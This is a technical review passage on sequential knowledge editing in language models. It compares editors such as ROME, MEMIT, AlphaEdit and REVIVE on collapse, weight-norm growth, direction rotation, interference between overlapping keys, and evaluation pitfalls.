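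Older experiments with long ROME sequences can mix the two faults. A random sequence of 1,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J would include about four that can break the model on their own. Such edits probably don't explain why Li and colleagues saw Llama-2-7B fail within 100 ROME edits, since a random sequence of that length has only about a 9 percent chance of including any of the 21 harmful edits for that model. Their result therefore conflicts with the one in *Butterfly Effect*, possibly because the two studies used different edits or editor settings.

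The difficult subjects are a problem for MEMIT as well as for ROME's code. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to apply the 107 difficult edits in sequence, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B collapsed in fewer than 60 edits.

### Recent long sequences

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*ManiEdit*, 2026) wrote longer passages, rather than one-word answers, into models. They made 500 single edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on three GLUE tasks after every 100. Two editors, AnyEdit and RECT, reduced accuracy to nearly zero on all three tasks by the 100th edit. With MOSE, scores fell substantially by 200 edits and were close to zero by 500.

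ManiEdit stayed within 1 to 2 points of the original scores throughout. Sentiment accuracy went from 93.8 to 94.2 percent, and accuracy at judging grammaticality went from 83.6 to 82.5 percent. ManiEdit penalises changes along the directions that ordinary keys use most, and steers each new update away from the keys of earlier edits. The group that developed ManiEdit ran these tests itself, and tasks this short may not reveal losses in long reasoning.

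The MOSE results also show that edits can persist after a model loses general ability. After 500 edits with MOSE, the model's answers scored 75.1 for similarity to the target passages on one benchmark, close to the 76.6 for ManiEdit. An operator who looked only at that score would have little reason to prefer ManiEdit.

#### Conflicting results for AlphaEdit

Chen and colleagues concluded that AlphaEdit largely preserves general ability after 100 medical edits. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, found that 1,000 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's MMLU score to 27.5 percent, roughly chance.

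Both studies used the same model, so the tenfold difference in the number of edits is the simplest explanation. The 28.3 percent loss on medical MMLU subjects at 100 edits was already a sign of trouble. But the edits also came from different domains, and Anand estimated the statistics of ordinary keys from 20,000 text samples instead of the usual 100,000. AlphaEdit's projection depends on those statistics, so the smaller sample could have weakened its protection.

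Xu and colleagues report edit success above 94 percent for AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B after thousands of edits, as do Wang, Lyu and colleagues. These figures are compatible with Anand's much worse results, because edit success can stay high in a model that has lost its general ability. Three of the five pairings of model and editor that Anand tested were at chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits, yet had 100 percent edit success: AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B, and MEMIT and an aggressive form of LoRA on Mistral-7B. MEMIT on Qwen2.5-7B still scored 60.5 percent on MMLU, so an editor's failure on one model doesn't reliably predict failure on another.

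### A loss that MMLU did not detect

Many deployed models receive documents from a search system along with the user's question. If a document contradicts what the model learned in training, the model must judge which to rely on. Few editing studies test this skill. Anand's main experiment tested whether editing a thousand facts impairs it on unedited facts.

The test questions shared no subjects with the edits. Of 500 candidates, Anand kept the 174 that unedited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly and confidently with three different prompt templates. For each question q and passage c, the basic measure was

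$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q,c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q,c)$$

Here y_mem is the unedited model's answer from memory, and y_alt is a competing answer. M is positive when the competing answer is more probable. Each question came with four kinds of passage. One agreed with the model's memory, one presented the competing answer as a genuine update, one stated it as a plain false claim, and one backed it with an unsupported appeal to authority.

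These scores rise for some facts and fall for others, so much of the change cancels out in the average. Anand therefore measured their spread. The edited model's scores were bunched together, so they distinguished less well between facts.

Halving every score would shrink the spread but leave each decision the same, so a smaller spread isn't harmful in itself. To measure harm, Anand calculated the error rate over a growing share of the decisions, starting with the most confident. The area under the resulting curve (AURC) is low when the model's most confident decisions are usually right, and it doesn't change when all the scores shrink by the same factor.

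The main control was random noise. Anand added random low-rank changes to the same layers, with the same size in each layer as the real edits. If any change of that size impaired the model's judgement, this norm-matched noise should have done so too. After 1,000 edits, the results were:

| Change to the model | MMLU (percent) | Perplexity | Spread relative to original | Rise in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
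| None | 62.75 | 9.80 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Norm-matched noise | 62.50 | 9.90 | 0.978 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 62.75 | 28.96 | 0.640 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50 | 11.49 | 0.622 | 0.102 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 61.00 | 39.23 | 0.460 | 0.124 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50 | 30.70 | 0.534 | 0.164 |

The gentle LoRA setting left MMLU unchanged, but AURC rose about twenty times as much as with noise. Error on the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 21.7 to 34.2 percent. LoRA and MEMIT shifted the model in opposite directions, with LoRA making it rely more on its memory and MEMIT making it more likely to accept information it was given. Both raised AURC by about the same amount.

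Every MMLU score in the paper is a multiple of 1/400, which suggests a sample of 400 questions. That is too few for the unchanged score to rule out a small loss of ability. The LoRA model's perplexity had also tripled. When Anand increased the random noise until perplexity reached 25.97, AURC rose by 0.088, not far below the increase with LoRA, although MMLU fell to 37.25 percent. If perplexity measures general damage better than MMLU does, such damage could account for much of LoRA's effect.

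MEMIT provides stronger evidence that editing does a specific kind of harm. The edited model's perplexity was only slightly above normal, yet its AURC rose more than it did under the severe noise. The harm also came from the combined effect of MEMIT's changes to five layers. Applying any one of these changes alone barely changed the spread, and removing any one recovered only about half the loss.

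It is less clear whether the damage depends on the new facts or comes from ordinary fine-tuning. In another control, Anand trained each edit towards a different edit's answer. After 100 edits, this reduced the spread as much as aggressive LoRA had with the correct answers, so Anand treated the aggressive LoRA result as an effect of fine-tuning rather than of editing. At 1,000 edits, the control was inconclusive because it destroyed the model when the editor was a closed-form method.

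#### Answers with retrieved documents

Anand then tested the models with an actual search system. For each question, the collection held a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one, along with 600 unrelated documents. The system retrieved three documents per question, and every version of the model received the same three. Accuracy was 59.2 percent before editing, 47.1 percent after gentle LoRA, 45.4 percent after MEMIT and 2.9 percent after AlphaEdit.

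This was a stress test in which every question retrieved all three competing documents, so ordinary searches should produce fewer conflicts. Across five versions of the model, the rise in AURC correctly predicted which version would be most accurate, but it was less useful for individual answers. For LoRA, the edited model's scores gave some indication of which answers would fail, but for MEMIT they were barely better than chance.

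The pattern held for paraphrased questions, for ZsRE edits and on Mistral-7B, but the rise in AURC there varied more than threefold between seeds that changed only the order of the edits. The ZsRE test had only 66 questions. The study also has a single author, so its finding needs replication before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

### What the usual tests miss

Most editing studies would have missed the damage that Anand found, and some common tests overstate how well the edits worked. In the *Mirage* paper, Yang and colleagues traced much of this to two habits.

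Teacher forcing can raise an edited model's test score. Suppose the answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" is "Horacio Coppola". With teacher forcing, the tester supplies "Horacio" before checking the next word, even if the model would have started with a different name. An early mistake therefore can't spoil the rest of the answer, as it would in normal use. For single edits to Llama-3-8B, with task instructions in the prompt, switching to normal generation lowered MEMIT's score from 90.7 to 78.6 percent and WISE's from 83.8 to 59.2 percent.

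The second habit is cutting the model's output to the length of the correct answer, which hides any errors that come afterwards. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model wrote the target answer, "April 1st", then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". In tests without task instructions, letting the model stop naturally reduced ROME's score from 95.4 to 47.8 percent and FT-M's from 100 to 20.2 percent. With instructions, the drops were smaller, from 78.3 to 55.6 percent for ROME and from 75.1 to 52.8 percent for FT-M. Some of the extra text only repeated the correct name, so the stricter score probably depends on whether the model stops cleanly as well as on what it knows.

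Yang and colleagues then removed both aids and made 1,000 QAEdit edits one at a time. Each cell below gives the share of edited questions that the model answered correctly, followed by the share of unrelated answers that stayed unchanged, in percent:

| Editor | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 53.1, 7.2 | 45.4, 20.4 | 22.9, 0.4 |
| MEND | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | – |
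| ROME (repaired) | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 2.8 | 0.1, 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.2, 0.0 | 0.2, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| GRACE | 1.5, 100 | 1.8, 100 | 2.2, 100 |
| WISE | 19.5, 18.4 | 6.0, 0.3 | 7.2, 10.4 |

No editor did well on both measures. The editors other than FT-M averaged only 2.8 percent on the edited questions; the paper's average of 9.3 percent includes FT-M. On Llama-3-8B, FT-M scored 22.9 percent, but the usual scoring would have given it 92.5 percent. The worst failures were still visible under the usual scoring, which gave ROME 3.4 percent and MEMIT zero on the same model.

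#### Narrow locality tests and misleading benchmarks

Locality tests are so narrow that a model can pass them even when it can no longer do much else. In Anand's three collapsed pairings, locality on neighbouring facts looked normal.

Scores on benchmarks with few answer options can rise as a model breaks. Li and colleagues used ToxiGen, which tests whether a model can classify statements as toxic or not. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 42.5 to 56.7 percent after 100 ROME edits, by which point its MMLU score was zero. Several other badly damaged models scored exactly 56.7 or 43.3 percent. These two figures add up to 100, so each model was probably putting every statement in one class.

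#### Perplexity as a warning sign

To test how well perplexity indicates damage, Yang and colleagues created versions of three models with perplexities ranging from normal to about 50,000. Performance on other tasks generally fell as perplexity rose. Fifty sentences were enough for a quick check, so an operator could run one after every edit. Perplexity depends on the text used, so it is best compared with the same model's perplexity on the same text before editing.

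The perplexity threshold of 1,000 used to identify collapse misses much of the earlier damage. After 107 ordinary MEMIT edits, Llama-2-7B's perplexity had risen only from 37 to 100, but its accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, had fallen from 18.6 to 1.2 percent. Low perplexity can also mean that the edits failed. MEMIT left GPT-2 XL's perplexity at 73 after the 107 difficult edits, but only 23 of them had succeeded.

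Perplexity does not reliably distinguish a working model from a collapsed one. In Anand's results, gentle LoRA and AlphaEdit had similar perplexity, at 28.96 and 30.70, but the LoRA model scored 62.75 percent on MMLU and the AlphaEdit model scored 27.5 percent.

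## How the edited weights grow and rotate

A single edit usually changes a matrix by a small fraction of its size, but the changes add up. The sum of 10,000 equally large updates is about 100 times as large as one update if their directions are unrelated, and 10,000 times as large if they all point the same way. Locate-then-edit methods put the whole sum into a few matrices and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

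Several groups have tried to explain collapse by changes in these matrices' size or shape. Much of their evidence is a correlation between a measurement and falling scores. The better evidence comes from experiments that limit one kind of change and check whether this delays collapse.

### Norm growth and the residual stream

In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, changing only layers 4 to 8. The norms of the edited matrices grew to more than ten times their original values under MEMIT and to about twice their original values under AlphaEdit.

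The growth can be even larger, and very uneven. Zhang and colleagues found that the norm of one matrix in GPT-J rose from 106 to 20,947 over 10,000 MEMIT edits, a factor of about 200, while the sum of the absolute values of its weights rose less than sixfold. Uniform growth would have raised both by the same factor, so most of the increase must have been in a small share of the weights.

A few oversized matrices can disturb the whole network because every component adds its output to the same hidden state, also called the residual stream. After L layers, it is

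$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l)$$

where a_l is the attention output of layer l and m_l is its feed-forward output. Before a later component reads the hidden state, a normalisation step rescales it to a roughly standard size. If the edited layers' outputs make the hidden state ten times as long, normalisation leaves everything that the other layers wrote at a tenth of its former strength.

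Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues compared the lengths of the vectors that each component added on 30,000 Wikipedia examples. In the unedited model, the feed-forward output of layer 8 made up about 1 percent of their total length. After 10,000 edits, it made up 7 percent with AlphaEdit and almost 40 percent with MEMIT. With MEMIT, the five edited layers together accounted for 85 percent. The researchers suggest that the editors succeed partly by making the edited layers' outputs large enough to override those of other layers, which also obscures information needed for other tasks.

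Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasons and Solutions for the Decline in Model Performance after Editing*, edited GPT-J one edit at a time and found that new edits largely stopped working after about 100 with ROME and 850 with MEMIT. The weights in the edited layers jumped in size at about the same points. This timing is consistent with weight growth causing the failures, but the growth could equally be a symptom of an editor that had already begun to fail.

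Norm growth isn't harmful in itself. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) examined versions of Llama-2-7B that had gone through continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of Python, full fine-tuning or LoRA. The norms rose in every case without harming the model. They think the growth was harmless because all the matrices grew together, which would preserve the balance between layers, but they didn't test this explanation.

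It is also unclear how much the norms can grow before the model is damaged. AlphaEdit only doubled the norms in Llama-3-8B, yet Zhang and colleagues found that the model's general abilities collapsed completely after 8,000 AlphaEdit edits in similar batches.

After 2,000 ROME edits to layer 17 of GPT-2 XL, Gupta, Fang and colleagues also found that hidden states beyond that layer had become shorter, with those at layer 40 about half their original length. The hidden states had also moved. Linear classifiers trained on the unedited model had identified almost perfectly which of two layers a hidden state came from, but on the edited model they often assigned hidden states from after the edited layer to the wrong layer. Later layers were therefore receiving inputs unlike those they had received in training.

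### Target values that go too far

Some of the weight growth may start before the solver runs, because the editor's search for a target value can continue long after the new answer has become the model's top prediction.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama-3-8B gave to edited facts and to facts it had learned in pretraining. The unedited model gave its known facts an average probability of 0.49. Edited facts averaged 0.99 with EMMET, 0.77 with MEMIT and 0.75 with AlphaEdit. The researchers then stopped each search as soon as the new answer was the top choice in every context it used. This lowered the averages to 0.61, 0.41 and 0.33, and cut MEMIT's time per edit from 8.7 to 3.3 seconds.

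Early stopping also helped with long sequences of edits. It raised AlphaEdit's edit success after 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B from 72.7 to 88.4 percent, and models kept their general ability for longer with both AlphaEdit and MEMIT. With EMMET, early stopping improved the editing scores but made little difference to general ability. EMMET had the most extreme probabilities, so it should have benefited most if over-optimised targets were the main cause of the damage.

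The researchers' second remedy was to add a penalty on the size of the weight change to MEMIT's objective. In the solution, the matrix that MEMIT inverts gains a multiple of the identity:

$$\Delta = (V - WK)K^\top(\lambda C_0 + KK^\top + \lambda_n I)^{-1}$$

Here W is the matrix before the current batch. The new term resists changes in every direction, including those that MEMIT's preservation term barely protects. They called the combination of this constraint with early stopping ENCORE. These were the results on Llama-3-8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits, with the first three scores in percent:

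| Version of MEMIT | Edit success | Paraphrase success | Neighbourhood score | Variety of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 373 |
| Early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 561 |
| Norm constraint | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 367 |
| Both (ENCORE) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 524 |

The constraint improved the edits more than early stopping did, but on its own it left the model's text as repetitive as before. Early stopping removed much of that repetition. On six general tasks, including MMLU, Llama-3-8B stayed near its original performance through all 10,000 edits only when both methods were used, while for Llama-2-7B the constraint provided most of the benefit.

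The constraint helped AlphaEdit and EMMET much less. AlphaEdit already penalises the size of each change, so a second penalty may add little. EMMET has to fit its targets almost exactly, which leaves less room to choose a smaller update.

### Linear or exponential growth

Edits could enlarge a matrix at a steady rate, or each edit could make the next one larger. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, derived the second kind of growth. They began with an editor that fits each target exactly, as ROME does, and replaced C₀ with the identity matrix for simplicity. If edit n has key k_n, and the layer's output for that key changes from p_n to q_n, the squared norm of the matrix changes by

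$$\|W_n\|^2 - \|W_{n-1}\|^2 = \frac{\|q_n\|^2 - \|p_n\|^2}{\|k_n\|^2}$$

This equation is exact. The update replaces what the matrix does along the key's direction and changes nothing along perpendicular directions. The matrix therefore grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that key lengths stayed nearly constant as edits accumulated, while the squared lengths of the old and new values rose roughly in proportion to the squared norm of W. The new values rose faster. Each edit therefore multiplies the expected squared norm by a factor slightly above 1, apart from a constant term, so the norm grows exponentially. If the squared norm increased by an average of about 0.46 percent per edit, the norm would be ten times as large after 1,000 edits. In the researchers' plots of MEMIT editing, the logarithm of the norm followed a nearly straight line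 for both Llama-3-8B and GPT-J.

The feedback probably occurs because the search for each target starts from the current model's output. MEMIT's cap on the search doesn't prevent this, because the cap rises if hidden states get longer.

Measurements by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* are consistent with this. They added up the MEMIT updates to one matrix in Llama-2-7B and calculated the sum's largest singular value, the most by which a matrix can stretch any input. It was 7.5 after 10 edits, 23 after 100 and 935 after 200. The individual updates must have become much larger, because a rise from 23 to 935 requires the second hundred to average at least 9 each, more than the first ten combined.

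Liu, Liu and colleagues derived their linear bound for history-agnostic editors by assuming that no residual exceeds a fixed length, whereas Liu, Zhu and colleagues let the target values lengthen as the matrix grows. A fixed limit is reasonable when an editor computes targets from a saved copy of the original model. It is much less safe for ordinary sequential MEMIT, which searches for targets on the edited model.

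The linear result is an upper bound for every sequence that meets its conditions, whereas the exponential result approximates average behaviour and is reliable only over the range where the measured relationships hold.

#### Breaking the feedback

Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested their explanation by fixing the length of the target values. They made 1,000 trial edits on the unedited model to find a typical length, then rescaled every later target to that length without changing its direction. If the other relationships still hold, the norm stays bounded.

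In tests that made one CounterFact edit at a time to Llama-3-8B, a model counted as collapsed at the first check where its combined editing score was 60 or lower. Rescaling delayed collapse from 400 to 1,500 edits for MEMIT. With AlphaEdit, the model collapsed at 4,000 edits without rescaling, but with rescaling it had not collapsed by the end of the dataset, at 20,877 edits. The rescaled AlphaEdit model also kept its general abilities through the full sequence, except for a noticeable decline on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

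Weaker edits don't explain the improvement from rescaling. In 1,000 separate tests with one edit per model, MEMIT's combined score was 88.5 without rescaling and 89.2 with it. The exact length hardly mattered, as the score after 4,000 edits varied by less than one point across chosen lengths between 4.6 and 6.0.

This is good evidence that growing target values cause part of the damage. They can't be the whole cause, because MEMIT still collapsed after 1,500 edits even though rescaling had suppressed the explosive growth.

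### Changes in the dominant directions

Two updates of the same size can do very different amounts of damage. Zhang and colleagues studied this using singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term in a matrix's singular value decomposition takes the input's component along the direction v_i, multiplies it by the singular value σ_i, and outputs the result along u_i. The v directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the u directions. The dominant directions are those with the largest singular values.

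Zhang and colleagues divided the input directions of feed-forward matrices in Llama-3-8B into ten groups, from most to least dominant, so that each group held a tenth of the sum of the singular values. For each group, they added a random change that affected only inputs along those directions, and they scaled every change to the same norm. Changes to the most dominant groups sharply reduced scores on general language tasks, while those to the last three groups had little or no effect. Dividing the output directions in the same way gave similar results.

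This experiment shows directly that the size of a weight change doesn't determine the damage. Anand's control supports this, since random noise of the same size as the real edits did almost no harm. But weight changes of equal size can change the outputs by different amounts. If ordinary inputs have larger components along the dominant directions, a change there will disturb the layer's output more, and that may be the only reason these directions are fragile.

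#### Twenty rounds of MEMIT

Zhang and colleagues tested whether real edits disturb the dominant directions by using MEMIT to write 2,000 CounterFact edits into Llama-3-8B, in 20 rounds of 100. Edit success and general ability were stable at first, fell quickly after round 10, and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. The dominant directions rotated gradually over the same rounds and were nearly perpendicular to the original ones by round 20.

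The researchers also measured how similar the dominant parts of the original and edited matrices were. This similarity fell sharply only after about round 15, some five rounds after abilities had begun to fail, so it can't serve as an early warning of the damage. Smaller rotations could still have begun to do harm sooner.

Apparent rotation may also be the result of growth. Suppose a matrix multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 1, so the first direction is dominant. If an update adds 5 to the second multiplier, that multiplier becomes 6 and the second direction becomes dominant. The dominant direction has turned by 90 degrees, but the matrix still multiplies the first input by 3. A large accumulated update can likewise make new directions dominant without altering the original ones.

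#### Filtering the updates

REVIVE, the method that Zhang and colleagues built on this account, removes the parts of an update that involve dominant directions. It first writes the update as

$$\Delta = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top$$

where α_ij is the strength with which the update sends input direction j to output direction i. It then finds the smallest number of leading directions, k, whose singular values make up 10 percent of the total. Finally, it sets α_ij to zero wherever i or j is at most k. The filtered update neither responds to dominant inputs nor writes to dominant outputs. REVIVE can filter the updates of any editor that changes the weights, and it recomputes the directions before each update.

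The models could take many more edits with the REVIVE filter. After 10,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, MEMIT's edit success was 83.5 percent with REVIVE and 0.1 percent without it. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, the models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86 percent of their original performance on six language tasks. Without REVIVE, performance under MEMIT had fallen almost to zero after 3,000 edits. REVIVE also worked with MEND, a hypernetwork editor. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to GPT-J, made one at a time, MEND's edit success was 81.2 percent with the filter and zero without it.

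Raising the share of protected directions from 10 to 30 percent for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B increased the neighbourhood score from 62.2 to 71.9 percent but reduced paraphrase success from 84.6 to 67.6 percent.

These results show that the filter works, but they don't establish that preserving directions is the reason, because the filter also nearly stopped the norm growth. The GPT-J matrix whose norm had reached 20,947 without REVIVE had a norm of only 163 with it. Protecting the dominant directions may keep hidden states normal and therefore keep later updates small, or the filter may simply remove much of each update. Shrinking MEMIT's unfiltered updates to the size of REVIVE's would help distinguish between these explanations. If the model still collapsed, preserving directions would better explain why the filter works.

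### Condition numbers and PRUNE

The condition number of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. Ma and colleagues argued that a rising condition number limits how many edits a model can take. For a stored key and value, they asked how far the key would have to move for the edited matrix to return the same value. They derived an upper bound on this distance that increases with the condition number. They also found that the condition number rose quickly under ROME, MEMIT and MEND.

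The argument has two weaknesses. A higher upper bound allows more disturbance but doesn't mean that any has occurred. The bound also concerns the key needed to recover a given value, while a running model computes the value from the key. The change in that value is Δk, which doesn't depend on the condition number. In the experiments, the smallest singular value barely moved, so the condition number mostly measured the growth of the largest.

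PRUNE, the proposed remedy, sums all the updates and finds any singular values larger than the largest one in the original matrix. It reduces the excess logarithmically and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. After 100 ZsRE edits with MEMIT, Llama-2-7B's performance on four general tasks fell almost to zero, but with PRUNE it stayed close to that of the unedited model.

Ma and colleagues applied PRUNE only once, after editing was finished, so it couldn't have worked by improving later target values or preventing feedback. Shrinking the largest parts of the accumulated update was enough to restore abilities, which is strong evidence that those parts caused the damage.

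However, PRUNE preserved general ability with MEND only up to about 20 edits. In tests on Llama-3-8B by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, PRUNE and unmodified MEMIT had both collapsed at the 400-edit check.

### Sparse updates

In their paper testing general abilities after editing, Gu and colleagues proposed RECT, which keeps the changes in each update that are largest relative to the weights they alter and sets the rest to zero. The changes it keeps can still accumulate.

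RECT's benefit depends on the model. In single-edit tests by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, RECT lasted for 2,800 edits on GPT-J, compared with 1,600 for MEMIT. On Llama-3-8B, both had collapsed by 400. Zhang and colleagues argue that selecting individual weights is the wrong approach because abilities depend on directions that combine many weights. That would explain RECT's failure on Llama-3-8B but not its relative success on GPT-J.

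### Hyperspherical energy

Hyperspherical energy measures how evenly the rows of a weight matrix spread out in different directions. To calculate it, researchers scale each row to length 1, which places it on the surface of a sphere, and add up a quantity that is large for pairs of rows that are close together:

$$E = \sum_{i\ne j}\|\hat w_i-\hat w_j\|^{-s}$$

Here ŵ_i is the rescaled row i, and s is a positive constant. The energy rises when the rows cluster together.

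Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, tracked this energy over 5,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B with six editors. Drops in editing performance consistently came with rapid changes in energy, and AlphaEdit, which kept its performance longest, also had the most stable energy. They also proved a lower bound on how much the layer's outputs change for a given change in energy. But the proof assumes small weight changes and perpendicular inputs of equal length, so it has little bearing on collapse, when the weight changes are large.

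Stable energy doesn't guarantee that an edit is safe either. Rotating all the rows together preserves the distances between them, and therefore the energy, but can completely change the layer's outputs.

The researchers' method, SPHERE, multiplies each update by

$$P = I - \alpha UU^\top$$

where the columns of U are the leading eigenvectors of WᵀW, and α controls how strongly SPHERE suppresses those directions. These eigenvectors are the dominant input directions v_i from the singular value decomposition. SPHERE is therefore close to the input half of REVIVE's filter, with the option of weakening the unwanted parts instead of removing them.

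Liu, Gu and colleagues made 15,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B with AlphaEdit and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top prediction. SPHERE raised edit success from 4.4 to 52.9 percent, and the model kept its original performance on four general tasks. This supports protecting the dominant input directions, but it doesn't show that energy matters separately, because the method never adjusts the energy directly.

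### Is growth the cause?

MOSE multiplies the weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix, which leaves every singular value unchanged, so neither the norm nor the condition number can grow, apart from rounding. Yet the model that MOSE edited in the *ManiEdit* tests collapsed within 500 edits. A model can therefore collapse without norm growth. Ordinary training can also increase norms without causing a collapse.

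For editors that add updates to the weights, growth is best understood as one cause of damage, rather than only a correlate. Fixing the length of the target values delayed collapse, and PRUNE restored abilities by shrinking updates already in the model. The evidence that rotation is a separate cause is weaker, because REVIVE also limited growth, and the condition number and hyperspherical energy may only correlate with damage.

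None of these measurements explains why the updates interfere. Part of the reason may be how much the keys of different facts overlap.

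## Interference between facts that share representations

Every key passes through the same matrix, so editing one fact also shifts the layer's output for any fact whose key overlaps with the edited fact's key. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) calls this overlap the fundamental reason long sequences of edits fail.

### From an edit to an untouched fact

Hu and colleagues started from the ROME formula. Edit i, with key k_i and target v_i, changes the output for its own key by δ_i = v_i − W_{i−1}k_i. After n edits, the matrix is

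$$W_n = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\,\frac{k_i^\top C_0^{-1}}{k_i^\top C_0^{-1}k_i}$$

Now take a fact j that nobody has edited. Multiplying both sides by its key, k_j, shows how far its output has moved:

$$W_nk_j - W_0k_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n}p(k_i,k_j)\,\delta_i, \qquad p(k_i,k_j)=\frac{k_i^\top C_0^{-1}k_j}{k_i^\top C_0^{-1}k_i}$$

The coefficient p is the share of edit i's change that carries over to fact j. If p is 0, the edit does not affect fact j, and if p is 1, fact j receives the whole change.

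The matrix C₀ enters because ordinary keys use some directions much more than others. Multiplying every key by C₀^(−1/2), a step called whitening, makes ordinary keys equally strong in every direction. After whitening, p is the cosine between the two keys multiplied by the length of k_j and divided by the length of k_i, so it can differ depending on which fact the operator edits.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and C₀ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, so whitening halves the first input. Fact j's key (6, −4) becomes (3, −4), and an edit's key (8, 3) becomes (4, 3). The original keys have a cosine of 0.58, but the whitened keys are perpendicular, so the overlap p is 0 and the edit doesn't change fact j's output. Two more edits have the keys (0, 5) and (10, 0), which whiten to (0, 5) and (5, 0) and give p values of −0.8 and 0.6. If each of these two edits raises its own output by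 1, fact j's output changes by −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2. If the edit with the key (0, 5) lowers its output by 1 instead, the keys and overlaps stay the same, but fact j's output changes by 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4.

When ROME edits a fact, it matches the target exactly, so only later edits add to the sum for that fact. The earliest edits therefore accumulate the most interference. MEMIT's λ increases the denominator of p, which makes each leak smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

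Hu and colleagues state that the interference grows linearly and tends to infinity. The growth is linear only if the leaks between facts mostly point in the same direction, because leaks in unrelated directions partly cancel and their total grows much more slowly.

### How much the keys overlap

A layer with three neurons can represent three features in perpendicular directions. To represent six, it has to let their directions overlap. Storing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition. Hu and colleagues looked for it in the keys of 128 CounterFact facts that all their models could complete correctly. They calculated p for every pair of facts in eleven models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama-2-13B.

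Some overlap appeared in every layer of every model. Most values of p were close to zero, but a few were much larger. The researchers compared models by kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails, and they interpreted higher kurtosis as weaker superposition. Kurtosis tended to rise with model size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, and was lower in later layers than in earlier ones.

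Kurtosis is a poor guide to interference because it measures a distribution's shape, not its scale. Multiplying every p by ten would make every leak ten times as large but leave the kurtosis unchanged. The researchers' plots show values packed more tightly around zero in larger models, which is better evidence of weaker overlap.

In the first layer of GPT-J, seven pairs of facts had a p of 1.00, and the next highest value was 0.13. The seven included the writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, and also Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. The names in each pair end in the same way, which explains the overlap more simply than Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the model treats such facts as closely related. The keys come from the last token of the name, and GPT-J runs the attention and feed-forward components of a layer side by side, so its first feed-forward component receives information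 only about the current token. Any two names with the same last token must therefore have the same key in that layer. An edit there that made French Mayakovsky's native language would do the same for Bukovsky, but MEMIT edits later layers, where the keys already reflect the rest of the name.

In Llama-3-8B, the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90 degrees, which Hu and colleagues took as a sign that models tend to store facts in separate directions. But random directions would produce much the same angles, since two of them in a space of 14,336 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.008.

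### Superimposed noise

The damage from a leak depends on both how strong the leak is and what change it carries. *DeltaEdit* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) separates these factors by writing each single-edit update as Δ_i = α_iβ_iᵀ. For any key k, the update adds (β_i · k)α_i to the layer's output, so β_i determines how strongly k triggers the update, and α_i is the change to the output.

Cao and colleagues then measured how much all the other edits disturb the output for edit e. They called this superimposed noise:

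$$\text{noise}_e = \Big\|\sum_i \Delta_ik_e\Big\|^2 - \|\Delta_ek_e\|^2 = \sum_{(i,j)\neq(e,e)}(\beta_i\cdot k_e)(\beta_j\cdot k_e)(\alpha_i\cdot\alpha_j)$$

The keys and updates completely determine the value of this noise, so it isn't random despite its name. It is unrelated to gradient noise, which comes from the choice of training examples.

The formula contains two kinds of overlap. If β_i · k_e is large, the key for edit e wrongly triggers update i. If α_i · α_j is large and a key triggers updates i and j with the same sign, their changes reinforce each other.

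The measure isn't a direct count of damage. If other updates exactly cancel edit e, the total change is zero and the noise is negative, even though the edit has vanished. In practice, Cao and colleagues found very large positive values. They made 3,000 single CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B and measured the last edited layer:

| Edits | Noise, MEMIT | Average triggering, MEMIT | Average triggering, AlphaEdit |
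|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.79 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| 500 | 2,781 | 0.032 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 20,370 | 0.200 | 0.004 |
| 3,000 | 111,939 | 0.481 | 0.002 |

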